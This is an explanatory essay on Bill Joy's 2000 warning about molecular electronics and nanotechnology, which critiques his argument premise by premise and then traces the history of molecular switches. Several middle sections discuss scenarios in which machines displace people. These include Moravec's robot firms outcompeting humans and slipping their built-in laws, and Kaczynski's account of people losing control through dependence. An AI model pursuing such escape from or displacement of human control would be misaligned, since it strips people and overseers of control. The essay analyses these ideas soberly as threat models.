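# Molecular electronics, nanotechnology and the risk of machines that displace humanity

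## What are molecular electronics and nanotechnology, and why did anyone think them dangerous?

Molecular electronics is the attempt to build circuits in which single molecules, or thin layers of them, serve as wires, switches or memory cells. It is a branch of nanotechnology, which covers any engineering at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, that molecular circuits would make computers powerful enough to run intelligent machines, which might then replace people. He also argued that machines built out of molecules could copy themselves out of control. Parts of this argument dated from 1986. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and had helped design three families of microprocessor, so his warning came from inside the industry.

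### One name, three things

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, according to *Just How Small Is “Nano”?*, a page from the American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative. A fingernail grows by about one nanometre every second, according to *How Small is Nano*, from NNCI, a network of American university laboratories. The size of atoms limits how small a structure can be. A gold atom is about a third of a nanometre across, so a cube one nanometre on each side has room for a few dozen of them at most.

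Most of what is called nanotechnology today is ordinary engineering at a very small scale. The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the subject give the range as 1 to 100 nanometres and explain that this range is singled out because a material's melting point, colour, strength or chemical reactivity may change when the pieces are that small. Coatings, fine particles and current computer chips all fall into this category. Their makers still deposit, etch or mix matter in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes.

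Molecular electronics is narrower than nanotechnology and still mostly confined to laboratories. Researchers aim to make a molecule work as an electronic component. Chemists can make the molecules in vast numbers by ordinary reactions in a flask, so the field doesn't need a machine that can build with molecules. The hard part is connecting them to one another and to the outside world.

Atomically precise manufacturing is a hypothetical way of making products with machines that put molecules in chosen positions, one after another, so that the designer decides where practically every atom goes. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler contrasted it with everything from flint axes to silicon chips, which he called "bulk technology" because their makers handle atoms in large groups. He proposed using "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably for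 the new style of manufacture. This led to much later confusion, because scientists and governments went on to apply "nanotechnology" to nearly anything small. Joy uses the word in both senses. He means atomically precise manufacturing when he writes that nanotechnology might destroy the biosphere, but molecular electronics when he writes that a new subfield of nanotechnology will soon be lucrative.

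### Switches, assemblers and doubling

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals lets current flow between two others, or stops it, and the output of one transistor can control the next. A digital computer is a large collection of such switches. In Drexler's example, the switches start in a pattern that stands for 2 + 2 and turn one another on and off until they reach a pattern that stands for 4. The switches don't have to be made of silicon, but manufacturers use it because they can print huge numbers of transistors on it by projecting patterns of light onto its surface (lithography). A molecule that switched reliably would do the same job in far less space. When Drexler was writing, in the mid-1980s, a single transistor still contained trillions of atoms.

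Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a fairly steady interval, which for much of the industry's history was about two years. It describes a trend and is not a law of physics. Engineers achieved much of the doubling by shrinking transistors, which cannot continue forever because transistors are made of atoms. Joy had expected the industry to reach physical limits around 2010. His forecast that machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 assumes that those limits are overcome and the doubling continues. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or one every eighteen months for thirty years.

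An assembler is the hypothetical machine central to atomically precise manufacturing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, reprints Drexler's 1986 description of the assembler as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, which is a long molecule with bumps that work like the holes in punched paper tape, and turns the pattern of bumps into movements of the arm. Conveyors bring in fuel and small reactive molecules. The arm carries each molecule to its place on the unfinished object, where it bonds on contact, then returns for the next. Chemists and engineers who take the idea seriously use the term mechanosynthesis for making bonds by pushing molecules to chosen sites.

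In a chemist's flask, by contrast, molecules tumble about and react wherever they collide. Suppose a chemist wants to replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a large molecule. Drexler points out that stirring in another chemical will seldom work, because nothing directs its small molecules to one site among so many similar ones. An arm could put the reacting molecule at the right site. Although one of Drexler's section headings reads "Universal Assemblers", Freitas and Merkle quote his qualification, from the same book, that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

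He estimated that the arm could perform a million operations a second, and gave two reasons for thinking this modest. A fast enzyme already processes almost a million molecules a second. Short limbs can also move faster than long ones. The arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so by his scaling it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as often.

The speed at which assemblers could multiply made people nervous. An assembler might build another assembler, with its own tape, and a machine that can do this is called a replicator. Drexler assumed that the complete system would contain a billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, a little under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions. Each copy builds copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings,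 there would be 2³⁶ replicators, which is more than 68 billion. If the doubling continued, he calculated, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

He added at once that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then. Bacteria double about as fast, but they have not outweighed the Earth because exponential growth lasts only while there is food and room. The "grey goo" scenario, in which artificial replicators loose in the open turn the living world into copies of themselves, therefore depends on how long their food and room would last.

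### From Feynman to Joy

Histories of the field usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959. The printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), begins with writing. If the text of the Encyclopaedia Britannica were shrunk 25,000 times, it would fit on the head of a pin, and each dot of the print would still cover about a thousand atoms. Feynman then turned to computers, which filled rooms in 1959. He wanted wires 10 or 100 atoms thick. He said that a computer with millions of times as many elements could "make judgments". It could work out the best way to do a calculation before starting it, and perhaps recognise a face. Built from 1959 parts, such a computer would have been the size of the Pentagon, and the time signals took to cross it would have limited its speed.

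Feynman proposed a way of making small things that he admitted was weird. An operator would use mechanical hands a quarter of normal size to build hands a sixteenth of normal size, and so on down, with ten sets at the first step and a hundred at the next. The process would end with a billion tiny lathes, each 1/4,000 the size of an ordinary one, which together would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He also asked what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one, and he saw nothing in physics to forbid it. But he expected that by the time his devices worked, chemists would be able to make any substance by their own methods, so the devices would be useless for synthesis.

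Feynman's 1959 talk already included both the hope of thinking machines made from tiny circuits and the hope of building things atom by atom. He presented both as promising and rather fun, and did not discuss danger. According to Open Culture's *Richard Feynman Introduces the World to Nanotechnology with Two Seminal Lectures* (2013), some have questioned how much the talk influenced the later field, though it was well enough remembered for Feynman to give an updated version, "Tiny Machines", in 1984.

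Drexler raised the danger two years later, in a book that is mostly hopeful. Its case for feasibility rests on living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a molecular machine that follows instructions on a molecular tape, so machines of that general kind are possible. Drexler thought engineers would first design new proteins, then use protein machines to build tougher machines out of materials such as diamond. He answered the objection that heat would shake such small machinery to pieces by pointing out that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations, because enzymes check and correct the copy. He expected the results to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", a window that runs to 2036. The chapter "Engines of Destruction" opens by naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to life on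 Earth. It warns that assembler-built organisms might crowd out natural ones, that advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people, and that governments controlling either technology might no longer need their citizens' labour.

*Engines of Creation* was written for the general public and contained few calculations. Drexler published the technical version, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. It has chapters on the questions a physicist would ask first: how far heat displaces a small part, how often errors and damage occur, how much energy the machinery wastes, and how mechanosynthesis might work. The book was theoretical, and nobody has ever built an assembler.

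The experiments of the late 1990s were in molecular electronics, where several laboratories reported that molecules could carry or switch a current. Joy heard these claims by word of mouth, and his essay describes how they changed his views. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and liked it. He writes that it calmed him, because if the abundance it described was coming, he need not hurry to solve present problems. He also knew about the dangers, and in 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not simply do their work and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He moved to Colorado, worked on the software that became Java, and put the matter aside.

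Two conversations led Joy to reconsider nanotechnology. In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them in the near future. Then in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics at the nanometre scale was now practical. This "radically changed my opinion about nanotechnology", Joy writes. He reread Drexler's book after more than ten years, was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its section on dangers, and judged the risks greater than Drexler had. He thought that molecular electronics would keep computers improving at the pace of Moore's law, or faster, for another thirty years, and that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, by 2020.

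Hasslacher's news changed Joy's mind, but Joy doesn't give the physicists' reasons for doubt or Hasslacher's reasons for confidence, and he cites no experiment. More important, the news was about circuits. If molecules can switch currents, that directly affects how powerful computers may become, but it is very little evidence that a machine can pick up a reactive molecule and bond it to a chosen spot. The physicists would have had to be wrong about that for assemblers to be close. Joy connects the two technologies by forecasting that molecular electronics would mature quickly, make fortunes within the decade, and so draw investment into nanotechnology of every kind. Drexler had expected the opposite order, with assemblers coming first and then building the tiny computers.

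### Two routes to catastrophe

Joy's essay therefore contains two arguments, and they need separate testing. (It contains a third, about engineered plagues, which belongs to biology.)

In the computing route, molecular circuits lead to very powerful computers and then to intelligent machines, which leave people without their livelihoods, their control over decisions or, in the extreme case, their existence. The molecules matter here only because they make computers faster and cheaper, and they could stay sealed inside a computer on a desk. Any harm would come from what the machines can do and what people hand over to them.

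On the construction route, the molecular machines are the hazard. If assemblers work, somebody can build replicators, which might escape from a laboratory by accident. Somebody might also build weapons on purpose, and Joy imagines devices that would attack only a certain region or only people with certain genes. None of these machines has to be intelligent. Joy was frightened that a small group with the right knowledge might build them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons had required.

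Joy links the two routes through self-copying, since an intelligent robot could presumably build more robots, and through the investment he expected molecular electronics to attract. Better computers would also help engineers design assemblers, and working assemblers could build better computers. Even so, either route could be possible without the other. If silicon chips improved enough, the computing route would not need molecular electronics, but the construction route would still need a machine that can put individual molecules in place.

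## How does the argument run from molecular computers to a world that does not need people?

Joy wrote a personal essay and never set out the computing route as a formal argument. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Molecular electronics will keep computers improving at least as fast as Moore's law until 2030, when machines will be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.
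2. That will give them as much computing power as a human brain.
3. With that much power, engineers will be able to build an intelligent robot.
4. An intelligent robot can make improved copies of itself, so a robot species will soon follow.
5. A species that meets a superior competitor almost never survives.

Joy concludes that he may be helping to build the technology that replaces our species. He presents this as a danger, not a certainty. Each premise relies on the ones before it, so the doubts compound. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three. But some of the outcomes that worry Joy require only some of the premises.

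Joy knew Moore's law from his own work on chips, but Hasslacher and the device physicist Mark Reed convinced him that molecular electronics would extend it. He drew most of the other premises from the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil, and a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who had murdered three people.

### Computing power and intelligence

Joy gives no figure for the computing power of a brain, but Moravec (1993) had published one in *The Age of Robots*. He started with the retina, whose nerve cells detect edges and movement much as a robot's vision program does, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match it. He scaled this up to ten trillion calculations a second for the whole brain.

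Moravec and Joy both spoke at a debate at Stanford University in April 2000. In the transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that robots could now have computers that ran about a billion instructions a second. A millionfold increase would bring that to a hundred times the ten trillion he estimated for the brain. Even at the slower pace he gave for most of the twentieth century, a thousandfold every twenty years, computers would pass ten trillion before 2030. Joy's second premise could therefore hold even if computing power fell far short of his first, provided that Moravec's estimate for the brain is about right.

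The estimate is rough, however. It assumes that programs can do the work of the rest of the brain as efficiently as they do that of the retina. Moravec acknowledged at Stanford that imitating a brain neuron by neuron, as Kurzweil proposed, would take more computing power. He also changed his comparisons with animals, equating a billion instructions a second with the power of a reptile in 1993 and with that of a guppy in 2000.

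The third premise is harder to defend. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, replied to Joy that chips can get faster without becoming smarter, let alone able to copy themselves, according to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Holland, another panellist at Stanford, asked Joy how much operating systems had improved in thirty years, and Joy answered that an operating system's function is fixed, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*. That may explain why operating systems had changed so little, but it is no reason to think other software will keep up with the hardware.

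Joy's own experience supports the doubters. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and wrote that they were "not nearly there yet". He had never felt that the software and chips he designed would make an intelligent machine. He mentions the fragility of software mainly as a reason to expect that intelligent machines will turn out badly. It is also a reason to expect them later than 2030, but he doesn't weigh these two implications against each other.

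Moravec's better argument for linking computing power with intelligence was that powerful machines can learn. He expected one generation of robots to repeat actions that had worked and drop those that had failed. The next generation would rehearse a task many times in a simulated world before trying it in the real one. A faster computer could fit in more practice, so programmers would not have to write every skill by hand. John Koza, who evolved computer programs by a process like natural selection, told the Stanford audience that his method had already produced circuit designs that people had earlier patented. He thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power. If Moravec and Koza were right, extra power would speed up the search for intelligence, but somebody would still have to find a method of learning that worked.

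Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, said that his forecasts rested on more than Moore's law continuing. He believed that the rate of technological change in general was doubling about every ten years. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the old pace. This figure comes from compounding the assumed doubling over ten decades, so it adds no evidence that the doubling will happen.

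### Robots as competitors

Joy calls the fourth premise "only a small step". The closest he comes to evidence that self-copying might be easy is a 1996 article by Stuart Kauffman on a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids that speeds up the production of more chains like itself. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, point out that Kauffman himself was unsure whether the discovery was more than a curiosity, and that a peptide is very far from a society of robots. The news site The Register made much the same objection in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*. A robot also contains motors, metals and chips. It would need mines and factories to copy itself, so a "robot species" would have to be something like a whole industry.

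Brown and Duguid also report a survey from a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The survey shows what specialists believed when research robots, by Moravec's account, got lost or stuck about once a day, but it is weak evidence about later machines.

For the fifth premise, Joy quotes a passage from Moravec's book *Robot*. North and South America were once separate, and marsupials lived in the south. When the Panama land bridge joined the continents, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems moved in. According to Moravec, they wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

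The migration was very lopsided, with few southern animals going north, according to Courthouse News' *When North and South America Met, Northern Mammals Won*. But NHPR (2013), an American public radio station drawing on the biologist Ed Wilson, reports that neither side had an obvious advantage beforehand. If biologists can tell which animals were superior only by seeing which survived, the rule that superior species win can't be used to predict the winner. Robots may be easier to judge in advance, because an employer can compare what a robot and a worker cost for the same job.

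A more serious fault in the analogy is that both sets of mammals were feeding themselves and their young, whereas a robot may have no interests of its own. Moravec himself wrote in 1993 that engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving people, and he compared it to the worker castes of social insects. Such a robot might take someone's job, as a tractor does, without competing for anything for itself.

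Moravec's market argument partly avoids this difficulty, because the competitors are firms. Robotic industries bid against one another for matter, energy and space, which drives prices beyond what people can pay. People who cannot afford the necessities of life die out, even if no robot is hostile to them. Moravec expected some delay, because governments can tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to support people, "perhaps for a long while".

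His 1993 essay describes the delay in detail. Once robots do the farming and manufacturing, most people can earn a living only by providing services to one another. Fewer of their customers draw wages from the basic industries, so money accumulates in the automated firms. In the extreme case, which Moravec calls ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can buy. Shareholders still collect dividends. Everyone else can still vote, and he expected voters to tax the firms and pay themselves pensions, with the retirement age gradually falling "towards birth". He described the same plan to Wired in 1995, according to Elon University's archive of old predictions.

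In the 1993 essay, basic goods become cheap, but in the passage Joy quotes, the price of resources rises until people cannot afford to live. The outcomes differ because firms that depend on human customers have to sell at prices people can pay. If robot firms trade mainly with one another, they have no such reason to leave people any land or energy.

Moravec thought this second kind of economy would begin in space, where firms would move dangerous research to escape high taxes on Earth. If a parent company failed, its research division would be left with no owner or customers. Elon University quotes him as calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These divisions would redesign themselves, and the laws people had built into them would gradually lose force. An entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning that another would use its materials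 and energy. In this account, machines develop their own interests through neglect and competition, without anyone planning it.

Rising prices also enrich whoever owns the scarce things. Moravec mentions a proposal by James Albus, a government automation specialist, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. People who held such shares, or land, would gain as robot firms bid up prices. People would be unable to afford to live only if they owned very little and also lost the power to tax. Moravec identifies one pressure on that power, which is that a community that taxes too heavily will drive its robot firms elsewhere.

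### Dependence and elite control

Joy found the Kaczynski passage in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which doesn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with his bombs and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage comes from his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which The Washington Post printed because Kaczynski had threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" if no newspaper published it. Joy calls his actions murderous and "criminally insane", and had felt that he could easily be the next target. He still saw some merit in the passage and thought he had to confront it. The reasoning doesn't justify violence, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it.

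Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and then considers who makes the decisions. In the first case, people gradually let the machines decide, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Society grows more complex until nobody can understand the decisions that keep it running. By then people rely on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski says this could happen without people choosing to hand over power or the machines trying to seize it.

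This could happen with machines much less capable than he supposes. A system that could only run the electricity supply or payments might become indispensable, even if it had no body and could not copy itself.

But machines that people cannot switch off are in control only if they also make important choices that people cannot check or change. Modern cities cannot do without electricity, for example, but the grid does not make their decisions. People could stay in control by keeping trained staff, manual backups and rival systems. An organisation that did without these would save money and might undercut its more careful competitors.

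In the other case, people keep control of the machines, but a small elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite may exterminate everyone else. A humane one may use propaganda or other means to lower the birth rate until most of humanity dies out. The elite may also look after everybody, provide hobbies and treat the dissatisfied as patients, so that people live like "domestic animals".

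Kaczynski writes that a tiny elite already controls large systems, and that this elite would gain better techniques of control and no longer need ordinary people's work. The second change matters more, because rulers have usually needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave these people power to bargain. But Kaczynski simply assumes that ownership will be concentrated. In Moravec's version, most people also become unnecessary as workers, but they live comfortably because they kept the vote and used it in time.

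### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expected people to join the machines. Computer Graphics World (2000) listed some of his predictions, including a future with no clear distinction between humans and computers, in which most apparently conscious beings have no permanent body. Moravec held a similar view. The Futurist (1999) summarised his proposal that engineers could replace every part of a person, down to the neurons, with something better, or that people could upload themselves into computers. He regarded intelligent machines as "children of our minds", and was untroubled by the prospect that human DNA would be "out of a job", as he put it in *Mind Children*.

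Joy took these worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book had already quoted Hillis as saying that he was fond of his body but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

Gradual change makes some disasters less likely because people have time to notice and correct mistakes. But it is a poor answer to Kaczynski's first case, in which people lose control because they get used to each step. Hillis was replying specifically to Kurzweil's merger, but even if people would accept that merger, it might not be good for them.

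Joy objected that a person copied into a machine might not be the same person, or a person at all. He thought a robot's existence would probably be nothing like a human one. The philosopher John Searle, arguing with Kurzweil in the hotel bar in 1998, had gone further, saying that robots could not be conscious. If Searle is right, uploading would kill people and leave convincing imitations. Merger would still end the biological species if a copy does preserve the person, but nobody would have to die. More computing power cannot settle which view is right, because an imitation and a real person might behave identically.

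### What each outcome requires

Joy uses "replace" for several different outcomes, and they do not all rest on the same premises.

| Outcome | What has to be true | Must machines copy themselves? | Must they have interests of their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose their economic role | Machines do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply | No | No |
| People lose control through dependence | Machines run vital systems that people can no longer check or replace | No | No |
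| Most people lose control to an elite | Machines replace workers, and a few people command the machines | No | No |
| People merge with machines | Engineers can rebuild or copy a mind in hardware | No | No |
| An elite exterminates everyone else | A few people command the machines and choose to kill | No | No |
| Competition drives people extinct | Robots or robot firms take the resources people need, and nobody stops them | Yes, at least as an industry | Yes, or firms must compete without regard for people |

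Only the last outcome depends on the fourth and fifth premises. The others require capable machines and certain choices by people. Even the last outcome does not require hostility, since a firm can outbid people for land without wishing them harm.

### Does society push back?

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre PARC, and his co-author Paul Duguid thought Joy was right to raise the alarm and that the threats were real. But they accused him of "tunnel vision" because he projected the technology forward and left out the people who would regulate it, buy it or refuse it. The physicist R. M. Langer had made the same mistake in 1940, when he predicted homes heated by uranium and cars with nuclear plants the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running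 in 2001. Technical problems, protests, regulation and rival fuel producers had all hindered nuclear power.

Brown and Duguid found a more recent case in genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years companies faced boycotts and new regulations, and farmers were uprooting plants they feared nobody would buy. In an older case, the economist Thomas Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount. At those rates, there would be 256 times as many people after 200 years but only nine times as much food. World population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus had not accounted for better farming and smaller families.

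Brown and Duguid describe technology and society as evolving together, each changing the other. They think institutions can slow a dangerous technology, and that people can invent new institutions when old ones fail. Americans founded many new institutions in the early twentieth century in response to crowded cities and new industries.

They also doubted that the machines would compete with people, arguing that software agents were good at sorting data but poor at judgement and so would complement people. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old. That part of the reply is now outdated, since machines learn, hold conversations and write software, but the argument about institutions doesn't depend on it.

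Joy could answer that failed forecasts about nuclear cars are a poor guide to a technology that works and saves its buyers money. Brown and Duguid themselves observe that real explosions of growth, such as the spread of the World Wide Web, are rarely predicted. Joy could also say that he never thought the outcome inevitable. He wrote that people could still change course, and he wanted them to give up some lines of research.

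His best answer, though he did not give it, is that society and technology can evolve together towards dependence on machines. Consumers resisted modified crops because they disliked them, but in Kaczynski's first case people like what the machines do. Firms reorganise around the machines and stop training staff in the old skills, so going back becomes more expensive every year. Social forces operate throughout this process, and they increase the dependence.

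Competition adds to the pressure. Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. Moravec told the Stanford audience that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", and he recalled a 1980s slogan from American industry, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". He was probably too sure of this. Nuclear power was valuable too, and public opposition helped to hold it back. His plan for universal pensions also relies on voters controlling immensely powerful firms, which is hard to square with their being unable to stop these technologies.

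Brown and Duguid's historical examples have a further limitation. Their list of early twentieth-century institutions includes the American Federation of Labor, but trade unions got much of their power from being able to stop work, and a strike achieves little against an employer whose machines can do all the work.

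## Did computers become a million times more powerful, and was molecular electronics the reason?

The first premise of the computing route combines two forecasts that Joy made in 2000. He expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative within this decade", and machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day to exist "in quantity" by 2030. The first forecast failed. No computer maker has adopted a processor or memory chip whose switches are molecules, in that decade or since. The second has already come true for one kind of arithmetic on one kind of chip, but those chips are made of silicon.

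### Why silicon seemed to need a successor

Mark Reed of Yale was one of the two scientists who convinced Joy that molecular electronics had a future. Reed and Tour (2000) made the case to general readers in *Computing With Molecules*, published two months after Joy's essay. At the time, chip makers could fit about 100 million transistors on a few square centimetres of silicon. If one of those transistors were the size of a magazine page, a molecular device would be the size of a full stop.

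Reed and his co-author, the chemist James Tour, also expected progress in silicon to end. Small transistors leak electrons into their neighbours, crowded transistors overheat, and each generation of factories cost more than the last. Many experts thought the end would come by about 2015, when a single factory would cost nearly $200 billion. Reed and Tour believed progress would almost certainly stop long before silicon chips could give a robot human-level intellect. If they were right, thinking machines would need a replacement for silicon, which helps explain why news about molecular electronics alarmed Joy.

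Molecules were also attractive because those in a batch are all identical, whereas chip makers have to work hard to make millions of printed transistors alike.

An electron in a molecule can have only certain energies, and it occupies a cloud-like region called an orbital. If an empty, low-energy orbital stretches from one end of the molecule to the other, electrons can pass along it, and the molecule acts as a wire. Twisting the molecule breaks up the orbital and blocks the current, so a molecule that a voltage can twist acts as a switch.

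### From a proposal to a switch

Researchers have pursued the idea since 1974, when Aviram and Ratner proposed the first molecular rectifier, according to the review *Single Molecule Electronics and Devices*. A rectifier, or diode, is a one-way valve for current. One end of their proposed molecule gives up electrons easily, the other accepts them easily, and an insulating bridge separates the two. Electrons should flow from the accepting end to the giving end much more easily than in the other direction. Aviram and Ratner had only calculated this, as nobody then knew how to attach a wire to each end of a molecule.

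The scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM's Zurich laboratory invented in the 1980s, made such experiments feasible. It holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. In the experiment that Reed's group published in 1997, two gold tips faced each other with room for one molecule between them. The molecule was a single benzene ring with a sulphur atom at each end, because sulphur sticks to gold. At five volts it carried about 0.2 microamperes, or roughly a million million electrons a second. Reed and Tour give its resistance as tens of millions of ohms. The experiment showed that a molecule could carry a measurable current, though a benzene ring only conducts.

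Two groups built molecular diodes in the same year. Robert Metzger's group at the University of Alabama used a molecule whose orbitals let current flow more easily in one direction. In the diode that Chong-Wu Zhou built at Yale, the one-way behaviour came from the contact between the molecule and the metal. It worked well, but it was an early sign that the contacts could affect a device as much as the molecule did.

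In July 1999 the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) and Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced a switch made from a layer of several million rotaxane molecules. The researchers linked several switches into a simple AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Each switch worked only once. That summer, Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics was "now practical".

Reed and Tour's own groups did better within months. They made a pore 30 nanometres wide, let about 1,000 molecules assemble themselves inside it, and put a metal contact on top. Each molecule was a string of three benzene rings with a lopsided middle ring, which let an electric field twist the molecule. The device could switch back and forth, and its current in the "on" state was over 1,000 times that in the "off" state. A modified version stored charge on the middle ring and kept a bit for nearly ten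 minutes, while ordinary computer memory of the time held one for a few milliseconds before a circuit had to refresh it.

The Los Angeles group also solved the problem of switches that worked only once. Collier, Mattersteig and colleagues, in *A [2]Catenane-Based Solid State Electronically Reconfigurable Switch*, used a molecule of two interlocked rings between a silicon electrode and a metal one. Two volts opened the switch, two volts in the opposite direction closed it, and about a tenth of a volt was enough to read it without disturbing it. It could open and close many times in ordinary air.

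By September 2002 HP had a 64-bit memory smaller than a square micrometre. *HP announces molecular electronics breakthrough* (Kalaugher, 2002) reported that it stored bits more than ten times as densely as silicon memory. HP's Stanley Williams said that layers of molecular switches could enormously extend silicon technology, according to IndustryWeek's *Technologies Of The Year*. His team thought molecules could supplement silicon within the decade and eventually replace it. Joy's first forecast was close to what researchers at the field's leading industrial laboratory were telling the press.

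### The missing transistor and a fraud

These devices all had two terminals and lacked the third one that controls a transistor. They also could not amplify a signal. Signals weaken as they pass through a circuit, so without amplification the output of a long chain of switches becomes too faint to read. Reed and Tour wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet found a molecular device that could both switch and amplify, and they ranked this as the biggest obstacle.

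In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, claimed in Nature and Science to have built transistors with a channel one molecule thick, and then transistors in which the current ran through individual molecules. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results. Physicists then noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained the same random noise. A committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University reported in September 2002 that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. Bell Labs dismissed him, and the journals withdrew the papers.

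The fraud doesn't discredit the independent work at Yale, UCLA or HP, but because of it the field appeared for about a year to have the component it most needed. In 2009, a team that included Reed did control the current through a single molecule with a third electrode, at a few degrees above absolute zero. One such transistor is still a long way from a circuit.

### When the metal did the switching

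HP's researchers found that their devices switched even with molecules that lacked the moving part thought to cause the switching. *Metrology for Molecular Electronics* (Richter and Stewart, 2003) described switching in a device that contained eicosanoic acid, a plain fatty acid. *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures* (Stewart, 2005) reported the same for layers of simple carbon chains. The thousand to ten million molecules in each device should have shared the current, but most of the switching seemed to occur in one or two channels less than 30 nanometres wide. Stewart suspected that the switching came from chemical reactions at the contacts, or from tiny metal particles that grew and dissolved.

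In *Comparison of Transport and Switching Characteristics of Ti/Molecule/Pt and Cr/Molecule/Pt Devices*, Taber, Miao and Ohlberg put a fatty acid between platinum and titanium to make a device they could turn on and off repeatedly. When they replaced the titanium with chromium, they could turn the device off but not back on.

Stewart, Yang and colleagues, in *Electronic switching in nanoscale titanium oxide devices*, then peeled switching devices apart and analysed the buried surface. Under many conditions, the titanium had formed several nanometres of titanium oxide where it met the molecules, rather than the carbide layer a few atoms thick that researchers had assumed. The oxide was doing the switching, which the group confirmed by building devices from platinum and titanium oxide without molecules. A voltage moved gaps in the oxide where oxygen atoms were missing, and this opened or closed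 a path for current.

HP went on to develop the oxide device as the memristor, whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The discovery of this useful inorganic switch came out of "a frustrating, decade-long hunt" for switching molecules, according to a news report quoted in the Foresight Institute's *new memory technology made possible by nanotechnology*.

Some rotaxane devices probably did switch as their designers intended. Green, in *Ultra-dense crossbar molecular memory circuits*, accepts that the molecules did not cause the switching when both electrodes were metal, but argues that they did when one electrode was silicon or carbon. His evidence includes how long a bit lasted. The "1" state decayed in about 58 minutes in large devices and in 90 minutes, give or take 40, in his junctions, which were roughly 200,000 times smaller in area. Similar times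 at such different sizes would be expected if each molecule relaxes at its own rate. The match supports his explanation but doesn't prove it, because the margin of error is wide and the top electrode was still titanium.

### The 160-kilobit memory

In 2007, Jonathan Green, a doctoral student in James Heath's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and his colleagues published a memory circuit that was the most ambitious circuit molecular electronics had produced.

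Its rotaxane molecule resembles a barbell with a ring around the handle. The ring has a positive charge and can sit at either of two stations. It normally sits at the first, where the molecule conducts poorly, and this state represents 0. Applying about 1.5 volts pulls electrons off the first station. The station is then positively charged and repels the ring, which slides to the second. The ring stays there for a while after the voltage stops, and the molecule conducts better. This state represents 1. About 1.5 volts in the opposite direction sends the ring back. To read the bit, the circuit applies 0.2 volts, too little to move the ring, and measures the current.

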